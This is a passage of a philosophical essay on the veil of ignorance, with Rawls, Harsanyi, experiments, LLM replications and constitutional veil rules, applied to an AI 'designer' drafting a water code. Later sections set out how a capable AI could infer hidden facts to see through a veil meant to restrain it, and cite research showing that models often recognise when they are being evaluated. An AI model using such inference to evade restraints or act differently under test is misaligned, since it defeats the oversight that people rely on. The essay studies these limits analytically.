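where a larger c means more caution. Setting c to 0 gives the average and 0.5 gives the square root. At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the logarithm replaces it. As c grows without limit, the choice approaches maximin. The person in the example switches from X to Y when c reaches about 0.75. Someone at 0.7 and someone at 0.8 are almost equally cautious and equally ignorant of their positions, but they choose different societies.

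In 2017, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed another compromise, which gives extra weight to the worst positions without ignoring the others. Suppose the lowest, middle and highest incomes get weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Society X then scores 32.2 and Society Y scores 35.6, so Y wins, but this result depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose.

A curved utility function may mean that a person dislikes gambling, or that extra income does less good to someone who already has plenty. For example, the first 10 units of water keep a family alive, while the last 10 may fill a swimming pool. An impartial chooser with no fear of risk could favour Y for this second reason, so choosing to protect the worst off isn't always a sign of caution.

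### Uncertainty about the future

The American political economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked for a veil of ignorance that people don't have to imagine. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they argued that people who choose lasting rules know who they are today but can't foresee their position in every decision the rules will govern. Clercy (2015), in *Uncertainty and the General Interest in the American Constitution*, summarises their claim that this uncertainty leads constitution-makers to choose rules that serve the general interest over their own.

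For example, suppose one water rule gives each farm household 80 units of benefit a year and each town household 20, and another gives every household 55. A farmer who is 95% sure her family will still be farming next year expects 77 units from the first rule, so she prefers it for a code that lasts only a year. But if the code will last fifty years, her children may move to town during that time. If she expects her family to spend about half of those years on a farm, the first rule gives them only 50 units a year on average, so she prefers the equal rule even though she is just as selfish as before.

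Buchanan and Tullock used this reasoning to work out how large a majority a group should require for its decisions. When few votes are enough, a person risks frequent losses from decisions that others make against her. Requiring more votes reduces these losses but makes bargaining take more time and effort. Suppose she expects to lose 30 units from decisions against her and 10 from bargaining if a seven-member council needs four votes, 18 and 16 if it needs five, and 0 and 60 if it needs all seven. The totals are 40, 34 and 60, so she would choose five. Someone certain of always being on the winning side would choose four, because she would lose only from bargaining.

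This veil doesn't require anyone to set aside what they know, but it hides only what they can't predict about the future. People still know their own conceptions of the good, since a farmer who can't predict where her grandchildren will live still knows what she thinks of wild rivers.

### Learning one's side before or after the facts

At their simplest, all these theories predict that people judge differently when they know their position. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested this by having pairs of participants negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit. Both participants read the same material from a case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They guessed what a judge would award, said what settlement they thought was fair, and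 then tried to settle while their legal costs mounted.

Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the case, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterward. Everyone knew their role by the time they bargained, so the difference came from whether they knew it while reading. People who already had a side apparently gave more weight to the evidence that helped it, and then expected the other person to see the case the same way.

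This is good evidence that ignorance can reduce partiality and not just make people careful, because someone guessing what a judge will award isn't choosing between a safe option and a gamble. It also suggests that timing matters, since a designer who studies the valley for a year as a farm owner and then imagines a veil may already see the facts as a farm owner would.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff later found a remedy that worked even when participants knew which side they were on. Participants listed the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. But both experiments concern one dispute under existing law, and people writing a law have more room to disagree about what would be fair.

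### Groups that choose a principle

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested the choice between Rawls and Harsanyi more directly, in an experiment they reported in their book *Choosing Justice* (1992). *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 34 groups of five students from Poland, Canada and the United States.

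The students first learned about four principles for distributing income. These were to make the lowest income as high as possible, to make the average as high as possible, to raise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and to raise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. Each student then practised alone for four rounds. In each round, she picked a principle, was randomly assigned to one of five income classes, and received $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income under the principle. She also saw how much she would have earned under the other principles.

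Each group then discussed the principles for at least five minutes and tried to agree unanimously on one. Their choice would determine their pay at higher stakes, and they did not know which incomes would be available. If they failed to agree, a random draw settled their pay. By Deck and colleagues' count, 23 of the 34 groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Only one group chose Rawls's principle of raising the lowest income as far as possible, and one chose the highest average income without conditions.

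So neither Rawls nor Harsanyi predicted the usual choice very well. However, the society that the popular principle selects depends on how high a group sets the minimum. With a minimum of 10, it selects society X from the earlier example, and with a minimum of 25 it selects Y, so students who agreed on the principle might still have wanted different societies.

We also can't tell from the experiment why they wanted a minimum. A selfish student might want insurance against drawing the lowest class, and a generous one might not want anyone else to end up there. We can't tell how much the veil changed their views either, because every group chose behind it.

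### Language models in the same experiment

Deck and colleagues repeated this experiment with groups of AI agents, each a large language model playing a university student. The agents took turns speaking and voted by secret ballot, and a running balance replaced the students' money. The main version used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Other versions used models from Chinese or other American developers, or Gemini agents working in different languages.

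| Group's choice | Students | Gemini | Chinese models | Other American models | Gemini in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average with a minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 17 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Total groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 |

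The Gemini groups made the students' favourite choice even more often than the students did. But the Chinese models chose Rawls's principle almost as often. Nearly half of the Spanish-speaking groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in a separate English version and 6 of 34 in Mandarin. Deck and colleagues found that both the model and the language affected the outcome, and they caution that similar totals don't make AI agents equivalent to human participants.

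A more basic problem with putting a language model behind a veil is that it will never belong to any of the income classes. The students could earn money, so the veil hid something that mattered to them, but the agents had only a number in a prompt. The agents may also have learned about Rawls, and perhaps about this experiment, from their training text. Their choices are therefore better evidence of what the models present as a fair answer than of what a self-interested agent would choose without knowing its position.

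*Fairness Behind the Veil*, a smaller comparison by Dong, Ma and colleagues, also found differences between models. It surveyed four open-source models about income distribution, social mobility and migration. Of these, phi4 tended toward egalitarian answers, while gemma3 favoured utilitarian or risk-tolerant ones. If a council asks a model to write its water code from behind a veil, the choice of model may partly determine the code, much as the choice between a Norwegian spectator and an American one would.

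Neuman proposes a better test, which would compare a model's choices when researchers tell it that it is rich or poor with its choices when it doesn't know. In some versions, researchers would tell the model that it has an equal chance of being each person. Others would use invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that the model couldn't rely on what it has read about real groups. If the model responded to the veil itself, its choices should change when the information about its position or odds changes, but not when only the names change.

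### Saving the greater number

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, asked people to reason behind the veil before making a moral decision. They ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One problem was the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Participants first imagined they had an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would want to happen. They would have a five in six chance of surviving if the person was pushed, and one in six if not. Participants then judged the ordinary version, in which they are not one of the six.

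People who had done the exercise were more likely to favour saving the greater number. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars, and a real choice between donating to a more effective charity and a less effective one. They report that the effects depend on impartial thinking, and that anchoring on the first answer, reasoning about probabilities or simply taking other people's perspectives can't explain them.

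Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that these findings support consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results. But the footbridge exercise gives people equal odds, which is Harsanyi's assumption, so it isn't independent evidence for his conclusion. It also doesn't count against Rawls's maximin, because somebody dies whatever happens. The worst outcome is therefore the same either way, and maximin favors neither option. Even a very cautious person would prefer a five in six chance of living to one in six. The experiments do show that a brief exercise can change how people judge a case in which they have no stake, an effect that the simple theory of self-interest behind a veil doesn't predict.

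The same research group also studied people with a stake in the decision. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked participants during the COVID-19 pandemic how hospitals should allocate scarce ventilators between younger and older patients. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the young. They reversed this view when asked which policy they would want if they didn't know their own age, and the self-serving bias disappeared. The first study had 414 participants, and a second with 1,276 replicated the result. Both were online surveys with plans registered in advance, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

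### Rules for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people choose a rule for an AI assistant in a game about harvesting trees. Each participant joined a group of four and got a field at random. Some fields had many trees and others had few, and participants believed they could earn more money by harvesting more. They could have the assistant either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the richer fields, or help the players who were worst off at the start. Some participants learned which field they had before choosing the rule, and others only afterwards.

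The researchers ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of choosing to help the worst off behind the veil divided by the same odds for people who knew their field. For example, if half of the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio |
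|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat, registered in advance | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels read only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The effect appeared in four of the five studies, but the large studies suggest it is much smaller than the first one implied. The effect may also depend on wording. In study 5, participants had charts of what each principle would do but no description of it in words, and the veil made no significant difference to their choices.

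After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. This tests Rawls's claim that people will still endorse their choice once the veil is gone. Some participants had chosen to help the worst off but now had a rich field, so they would lose out by repeating that choice. In study 2, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated it anyway, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest behind the veil and then got a poor field, only 29% repeated their choice. The extra round was hypothetical, however, so repeating a choice had no real consequences for them.

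Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students mostly preferred a high average with a guaranteed minimum, and some of Weidinger and colleagues' participants might have too if it had been offered. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Laura Weidinger and her co-author Iason Gabriel called the work a proof of concept with a relatively small sample from the United Kingdom. They added that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods.

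### Impartial or only cautious

People behind a veil may protect the worst off because they care about whoever ends up there, or because they fear ending up there themselves. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness matters more than this fear. In study 1, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51%.

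That comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the most disadvantaged will naturally describe the choice as fair, whatever the motive. Answers to a general questionnaire about risk are less closely tied to the choice. One participant wrote that, since they didn't know which field was coming, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone". This could express a commitment to fairness or a wish to protect themselves against a bad outcome.

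Study 4 makes caution look more important. Participants knew the other players were bots, so they had nobody else to treat fairly. The veil still made them more likely to choose help for the worst off, but it had no significant effect on whether they stood by that choice when it would leave them worse off. Perhaps caution is enough to make people choose a protective rule, but they need some concern for others to keep supporting it once they know they are safe. With only 253 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

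An earlier experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated the two motives more cleanly. Weidinger and colleagues report that she compared choices made behind a veil, which affected other people, with choices that affected only the chooser. Caution applies equally to both, but participants gave more priority to the worst-off position when another person might occupy it, so caution can't account for the whole effect.

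The best-supported finding is that people who don't know their position favour themselves less. It appears in the lawsuit, the ventilator studies and most of the harvesting studies. Findings about which rule people then prefer are much less consistent, because the preference changes with the options, wording and odds that researchers give them. An ordinary person writing the valley's water code behind a veil would probably guarantee every household some water, partly out of concern for others and partly out of fear of going without. A designer that lacked both motives could leave the guarantee out, even if it didn't know which household would be its own.

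## What ignorance cannot remove

A designer behind a veil of ignorance still has to prefer some rules to others, which requires some view of what is worth having. If the designer keeps its own view, that view will shape the rules it writes. If the veil removes that view, someone has to supply a substitute for the designer to choose by, and the rules will then reflect the values in that substitute.

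Suppose the designer that wants a living river doesn't know whether it will be a farmer, a townsperson or someone who fishes, but remembers what it thinks of rivers. It will reserve 40 of the river's 100 units of water for wildlife, because it would want that in any of the three positions. So the council makes it forget its opinion of rivers too, and tells it to get as much water as it can for its household, whichever household that turns out to be. Given a choice between a code that leaves 40 units in the river and one that leaves none, the designer now picks the one that leaves none, because households then share 100 units instead of 60 and the council's instruction gave wildlife no weight.

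The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel among the critics who argued that people who had forgotten their main purposes in life could not choose ethical principles at all. The usual reply is that people with very different purposes all need some of the same things, such as personal security. That answers the charge that choice is impossible, but it leaves open whether any list of such things serves every way of life equally well.

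### Whether everyone wants primary goods

Rawls's substitute was his list of primary goods, such as rights and income. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why he needed one. Rawls held people responsible for their conceptions of the good, so he could not call those conceptions mere luck, as he did with class and talent. Kis suspects that Rawls hid them from the parties because nobody is responsible for how many others share her view. If the parties knew their views, a majority could hold out for principles that suited it. When they don't know, they all have identical interests, and one of them picked at random can choose for everyone.

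But the parties behind the veil also have only primary goods to aim for. Kis points out that this is safe only if none of them could find, when the veil lifts, that she holds a view that conflicts with having more of these goods and matters more to her than they do.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel denied this in *Rawls on Justice* (1973). He argued that money and liberty are more useful to someone who wants to follow her own path than to someone who believes that people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one that works together to develop the higher human capacities. Nagel concluded that the original position assumes a liberal, individualist view of the good. Adina Schwartz raised a related objection in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973). If the parties prefer more wealth to less, they will help to create a society that does too, and one of them may then discover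 that she is a socialist who finds such a society unacceptable.

Rawls had already observed that nobody would have to accept more of these goods than she wanted. This works for a person who prefers few possessions. It doesn't help someone in the valley who loves the river, because if she leaves her share of water in the channel, the next farm downstream can pump it out. She needs most of her neighbours to leave some as well, and a bigger share of her own won't make them do so.

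Kis develops the objection through self-respect, which Rawls called perhaps the most important primary good. Rawls thought that people draw their sense of worth from equal rights and from associations they choose to join. Suppose the parties must choose between a society of private property and markets, and one in which relatives and neighbours have overlapping claims on the same land and owe one another help. Rawls's account of self-respect favours the market society. Someone who thinks self-respect properly comes from belonging to the community one was born into will say that Rawls is wrong about its sources. Kis thinks neither side in this disagreement need be unreasonable.

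Kis looks at several ways to rescue the list. One is Allen Buchanan's argument that any rational person admits that her conception of the good may be mistaken, and will therefore want the means to live by a different one. Kis replies with the case of an ascetic who works hard and gives away everything beyond bare subsistence because there is so much misery in the world. By Buchanan's argument, the ascetic should save some of his income in case he becomes a hedonist in old age, but then he would fail to live by what he now believes.

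Will Kymlicka defended Rawls differently, arguing that a communal way of life needs many participants, and that if too few people freely choose to join, this doesn't show that the rules are biased. Kis answers that people can destroy communal life without choosing to. For example, a farmer with a good harvest might sell part of it, assuming that her neighbours will go on sharing theirs. If most farmers do the same, nobody can rely on sharing any more, and everyone has to depend on the market.

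Kis thinks that asking who suffers more, the communalist in a market society or the individualist in a communal one, only restates the dispute, because the answer depends on whose sense of loss is justified.

In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls replied to his critics that a wish for wealth is not individualist, since associations need wealth too. He also argued that principles of justice must be fair to persons but need not favour every conception of the good equally. He went further in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), admitting that he had left it unclear whether primary goods depend only on facts about human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He now based them on that ideal, defining them as what people need as free and equal citizens, which may differ from what they want.

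This clarifies the theory but accepts half of the dilemma, because the list now openly depends on a moral ideal. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987), Nagel had already described the suspicion that liberal impartiality is a sham that really serves "a secular, individualistic, and libertine morality". He also noted that liberals claim to justify toleration to devout people as well as to sceptics.

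Kis concludes that Rawls's contract is untenable. That may be too harsh if we only want a rough guide, because clean drinking water and protection from violence suit nearly every way of life. But a list of such goods gets harder to defend as it gets more detailed, and a water code needs a lot of detail.

### How much the veil should hide

The philosopher R. M. Hare asked why Rawls's veil hides so much. In *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973), he argued that a chooser who doesn't know which person she is can't favour herself, however much she knows about everyone else. He called a veil that hides only her identity "economical". Rawls's parties also don't know their society's history or wealth, which impartiality doesn't seem to require. Hare thought that a chooser behind the economical veil would reason as a utilitarian, and he suspected that Rawls had hidden the extra facts to avoid this result.

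Rawls hid the circumstances of particular societies because he wanted principles that could judge any society, and he considered those circumstances irrelevant and possibly misleading. But he also worked partly backwards, and openly said that he wanted to define the original position so that it gave the desired solution. He called his method reflective equilibrium. As Kis describes it, a person starts with her considered judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and then revises whichever judgements or principles seem less secure until the two fit together. She can also adjust how much the veil of ignorance hides.

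Philosophers can reasonably work this way, because their readers see each adjustment and can dispute it. The practice is more worrying when the result is a law and whoever sets up the veil has a view about what that law should be. A designer that knows how few of the valley's residents live on farms, and gives itself an equal chance of being any resident, will give the town nearly all the weight. If the council thickens the veil by hiding the numbers, the designer may treat farm and town as two positions of equal importance. Both versions hide the designer's own place in the valley, so a council member who wants to help the farms could argue for the thicker veil and seem impartial.

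### Disagreement without self-interest

Rawls lets one party behind the veil of ignorance choose for all because the parties have the same information and find the same arguments convincing. *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance* (Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues, 2014) argues that people could still disagree there. The veil removes disagreements that come from self-interest, but not deeper moral ones.

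The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave an example of a deeper one in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Three children each claim the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, one is so poor that he has no other toys, and one spent months making it. A stranger who will never own the flute could sincerely side with any of them, much as the American and Norwegian spectators divided other people's money by different principles. Rawls later stressed that even impartial and altruistic people will disagree about morality and religion, because the evidence is complex and their experience differs. But he treated this disagreement as a fact the parties know about the society they are choosing for, and didn't let it divide the parties.

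Muldoon and colleagues add that disagreement has a different structure behind the veil. Two farmers who both want more water can bargain, for example by agreeing that one takes extra in June and gives some up in August. But disinterested designers who disagree about what is fair have nothing to trade, because none of them would gain by winning. Muldoon and colleagues suggest that models of consensus suit this situation.

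The best-known model of this kind comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner. Each person states a figure, decides how much weight to give her own judgement and everyone else's, and moves to the weighted average. Then they all repeat the process. Suppose one designer would leave 40 units in the river and her colleague would leave 10. She gives her own judgement a weight of 0.7 and his 0.3, while he gives his own 0.6 and hers 0.4.

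| Round | Her figure | His figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| Eventually | 27.1 | 27.1 |

The view they agree on blends their two conceptions of the good and is no more neutral than either. In this model, the less weight one person gives the other's judgement, the closer the agreement is to that person's original view. If she had given his judgement no weight, she would have stayed at 40 and he would have moved all the way to 40. A designer that is sure it is wiser than its colleagues may give their judgement no weight, and they may defer to it because they also believe it is wiser.

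### People who are not behind the veil

Sen also objected that Rawls's procedure consults only the members of the society whose rules are being chosen. He called this closed impartiality and contrasted it with the open impartiality of Adam Smith's spectator, who could come from anywhere.

Suppose the valley's river runs on to a delta, where people in another country catch fish. The people behind the valley's veil would be perfectly impartial among themselves, but they might all agree to use all 100 units, since none of them could turn out to live in the delta. Sen also worried about prejudices that a whole society shares. He cited Smith's remark that custom had led the ancient Greeks, even Plato and Aristotle, to accept the killing of unwanted infants. An Athenian might never have questioned the custom even after imagining being any other Athenian, though a visitor might have questioned it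 at once. Bentham relied on this same advantage of outsiders when he argued for a foreign draftsman.

Rawls dealt with relations between societies separately, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined a second original position in which the parties represent whole peoples and don't know how large or powerful their own people is. This would give the delta's people a representative, but it still wouldn't open the valley's own customs to criticism from foreigners.

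People who don't exist yet raise a stranger problem, because the rules may affect which of them are born. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, write that theories of this type face "profound challenges" over justice between generations. Rawls assumed that the parties all belong to one generation, without knowing which. Earlier generations have already saved for them or failed to, whatever they decide, so a party that cares only about its own share has no reason to save for later generations. Rawls first had the parties care about their descendants, as heads of families would. After criticism, he had them choose a principle they could assume earlier generations had also followed. Both times he had to add an assumption to the veil, because ignorance alone didn't protect people born later.

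The valley's fish are even worse off, because no one behind the veil of ignorance can turn out to be a fish unless someone has already decided to include fish. Whoever decides that must do so before the veil is in place, while she still knows who she is.

### Working out what the veil hides

So far the choosers have stayed as ignorant as the veil requires. A very able chooser might not, because it can work out hidden facts from the ones it still has. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If A and B are the only two groups the chooser could belong to, then after it finds a clue

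P(A given clue) = P(clue given A) × P(A) / [P(clue given A) × P(A) + P(clue given B) × P(B)]

Suppose a designer knows only that it has an even chance of belonging to a farm household or a town household. It then notices that it knows how to set an irrigation gate. If 40% of farm people can do this and 10% of townspeople can, the clue is four times as likely for a farmer, and the designer's chance of being one is

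(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.25 = 80%

A second clue of the same strength would raise this to 94%, provided the two don't overlap. Knowing how to set the gate and owning a manual about it would mostly count as one clue.

A selfish designer can be far from certain which group it belongs to and still change the rule. In the earlier choice, the unequal code gives 80 units of benefit to farm households and 20 to town households, while the equal code gives everyone 55. At even odds of being in either group, the designer expects 50 from the unequal code, so it picks the equal one. If it has an 80% chance of being in a farm household, it expects 68 from the unequal code and switches. It would switch at any chance above about 58%, so starting from even odds, a clue only one and a half times as likely for a farm household as for a town household would be enough.

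The starting odds also matter. If the designer had begun with an equal chance of being any of the valley's residents, its chance of living on a farm would have been about 1%. One clue would have raised that to only 4%, and it would have taken four clues for the designer to prefer the unequal code. Harsanyi's equal chances therefore protect fairly well against a designer from a small group, but only when the evidence is weak.

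Clues affect maximin much less. A designer that looks only at the worst position will protect the town even if it is 99% sure it lives on a farm, and will stop only when it can rule out the town completely. But Rawls defended maximin partly by arguing that the parties have no reliable probabilities. A designer that can calculate them therefore has one less reason to use maximin.

### What deletion leaves behind

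Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to make automated decisions fair. A bank might delete race from its loan records in the hope that a program without that information cannot discriminate by race. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) called this "fairness through blindness" and explained that it fails because of "redundant encoding". A person's address, purchases and browsing history may together reveal her race almost as well as the deleted entry did. Patterns that predict repayment may also follow race closely, so the program can discriminate even if nobody intended it to.

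In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) measured how much ordinary records can reveal, using the pages that more than 58,000 volunteers had liked on Facebook. Given one Black and one white American, their statistical model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. Given a Democrat and a Republican, it did so 85% of the time.

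Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly. It must treat two people no more differently than they differ in ways that matter for the task. Someone has to decide what matters, and the researchers suggested that an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, might supply this measure of similarity. Their remedy replaces ignorance with an explicit standard, so the council must again choose values for the designer to use, as it did with primary goods.

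Language models can infer personal facts from much less orderly material. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got about 85% right on the first guess. In their example, a person complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and a model infers that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Software that strips out names and places gave the users limited protection. The answers counted as correct were human readers' confident guesses, so the score partly measures agreement with people. The test also left out users whose traits the readers couldn't infer.

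*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), a later paper by the same group, describes a defence in which one model tries to guess the traits of a text's author and another rewrites the text to remove the clues. This protected people better than commercial tools did. It suggests that whoever maintains a veil needs an assistant about as good at guessing as the designer. If the designer is far more capable than anything the council can test it against, the council can't know which details to remove.

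A veil has to hide facts about the chooser's own situation, and for a model one such fact is whether it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. More capable models have appeared since.

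None of this work shows a model using what it inferred to write a better rule for itself. It shows only that removing explicit information is a weak way to keep a capable agent ignorant. A council could instead draw lots for the designer's household after the code is finished, so that nothing in the designer's files could reveal the answer. But the draw has to give the designer a real place in the valley, and it doesn't affect an agent that will never need the water or change the designer's opinion of rivers.

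### A test of arguments or a restraint on an agent

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment, and he never proposed to make anyone actually ignorant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the parties behind the veil are artificial persons, and the experiment helps real people sort relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. Munoz-Dardé complains in *Equality & Justification* that readers often present the veil as a way to draw a conclusion that rational choice theory requires.

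A person who knows her own position can still use the veil as a test. Suppose the owner of the oldest farm argues that the oldest farms should get water first, and a neighbour asks whether she could defend this without relying on the fact that she owns one. She doesn't have to forget her farm to answer, and if she has no other argument, everyone can see that she has failed the test. But as Kis stresses, people outside the thought experiment know their own positions and can exploit them, so the test works only for those who already want to be fair. A veil that restrains an agent is meant for cases where nobody trusts the agent to set its own advantage aside.

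Inference therefore undermines the veil only when it is used as a restraint. A person taking the test already knows everything about herself, so guessing it tells her nothing new. The objection to primary goods applies to both uses, but the test leaves more room to answer it. Someone who loves the river can read the list, see that living rivers aren't on it, and complain. When the council uses a veil as a restraint, it settles the list before the designer starts work, and the designer has forgotten any reason it had to object.

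Hare's question matters most for the test, since each extra fact that people must disregard can change which arguments succeed. As a restraint, his economical veil has a mixed effect, because the council has only one thing to keep secret but the designer has much more information to work it out from.

If Muldoon and colleagues are right, two incompatible codes can both pass the test, and the council will need another way to choose between them. Under a restraint, the result will still depend on which designer the council picked. A test can meet Sen's objection more easily, because anybody can ask how the code looks from the delta. A selfish designer under restraint considers only the places it might end up in, so the council would have to add the delta to the draw.

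The test is weaker when the person taking it is very able. Asked for an argument that doesn't mention her farm, a clever owner can say that early claims reward those who take the risk of building canals. That argument would be just as good coming from someone who owned nothing. But if there are ten respectable arguments about who should get water first, five for the town and five for the farms, she will offer only the five that help the farms. Each of them can pass the test honestly, and the neighbours would notice the missing five only if they thought of them for themselves.

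## Constraints on the form and procedure of lawmaking

A very able designer may see through a veil of ignorance, but most constitutional restraints on lawmakers don't depend on one. They limit what laws lawmakers can make, or how they can make them, even when lawmakers know who they are. Suppose the owner of the oldest farm writes the valley's water code knowing everything about her own soil, canal and debts. The council can still forbid her to name any farm in the code, to punish people for what they did last summer, or to bring a rule into force before the next harvest.

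### Uncertainty about who gains

Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, treats several of these limits as veil rules. Rawls's parties don't know who they are, so they can't tell whether they will gain from a rule. Real lawmakers know who they are, so veil rules in real constitutions usually make the effects of a decision uncertain instead. If an official who regulates the stock market has to put her shares in a blind trust, she can't tell which decisions would make her richer.

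A conflict-of-interest rule instead makes her certain that she won't gain. It might require her to sell the shares, or it might give the decision to someone else. When the US Senate tries a president, for instance, the Chief Justice presides, because the Vice President would take over the presidency after a conviction. The French framers who barred themselves from the next legislature also used a conflict-of-interest rule. A veil rule would have filled the new seats by lot, so that no framer could count on one. Vermeule thinks a lottery is the most direct way to create uncertainty, and he is surprised that the US Constitution has no explicit lotteries.

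He wants veil rules to stop only the crudest abuses, such as lawmakers punishing their enemies retroactively or raising their own pay. Rawls and Harsanyi would both condemn those, so a constitution can forbid them without deciding between maximin and average utility. But like conflict-of-interest rules, veil rules don't constrain a designer's conception of the good. The designer that reserved 40 units of water for wildlife could still do so through a general law that applies only to the future and takes effect in ten years.

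### General laws, made in advance

To show what two common requirements do, Vermeule imagines three laws that punish theft with death.

| Whom the law condemns | General | Applies only to the future |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who steals from now on | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone who has stolen in the past | Yes | No |
| Anyone named Vermeule who steals from now on | No | Yes |

Legislators who pass a law punishing past thefts may not know everyone it will catch, but they only have to check that they and their friends have never stolen. A law that covers only the future conduct of people named Vermeule gives them a chance to obey it, but poses no risk to legislators with other names. Only a law that covers everyone's future conduct could one day catch the legislators who passed it, which gives them a reason to keep the penalty reasonable.

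In the valley, a requirement that rules be general would stop the farm owner from writing a rule that gives her own farm, by name, 5 extra units of water. But she could still write that every farm with a canal longer than five kilometres gets 5 extra units to make up for leaks. If hers is the only such farm, the result is the same. Governments do this too. Germany's tariff law of 1902 described Alpine cattle without naming a country. It set a special rate for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month each year grazing above 800 metres.

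An able designer rarely needs such an odd description. If each condition in a rule halves the eligible group, six conditions are enough to reduce forty farms to one, and the designer can scatter them through the code.

American lawyers have suggested testing laws like these by asking whether the group is closed, meaning that nobody can ever join or leave it. This test would catch a rule about canals that farmers dug before 1900, but not the rule about long canals, because any farmer could in theory dig one. Vermeule explains that it also catches laws that seem harmless, such as one that requires people with epilepsy to get a licence before they operate dangerous machinery. Judges could instead ask whether the legislature meant to punish the group, but they would then have to work out the lawmakers' motives, which a purely formal requirement was supposed to make unnecessary. In 1977 the Supreme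 Court upheld a law that applied only to former President Nixon's papers, on the ground that he was "a legitimate class of one", a decision Vermeule calls dubious.

The ban on retroactive laws stops a lawmaker from choosing whom to punish by looking at what people have already done. After a drought, the farm owner might check that she didn't pump water at night last August, then fine everyone who did. If she can fine only future pumping, her neighbours can change their habits, and her own son might forget the rule and have to pay. But if the town's old pumps have to run all night to fill its tanks, she can still write the rule knowing that the town will be fined.

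Vermeule argues for laws that look only to the future because predicting who will win and lose is harder than looking back to see who did. So Congress should set the rules of presidential succession before a president dies, when nobody yet knows whose ally would benefit. In 1886 a senator recommended a bill on counting electoral votes because it had come up early in a presidency, when neither party could gain from it. The argument weakens as the designer's foresight improves. A ban on retroactive laws hardly restrains a designer that can predict next summer's pumping almost as well as it can look up last summer's.

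The US Constitution's bans on retroactive and targeted punishment still allow many favours. Vermeule thinks this gap is smaller than it looks, partly because other clauses limit favours to particular people, and partly because people resent a special burden more than they resent missing a special benefit. His defence doesn't work well for sharing a river's water, because every extra unit for one farm has to come from someone else. A designer can therefore harm others as much by giving one farm extra water as by fining them.

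### Laws that last and laws that wait

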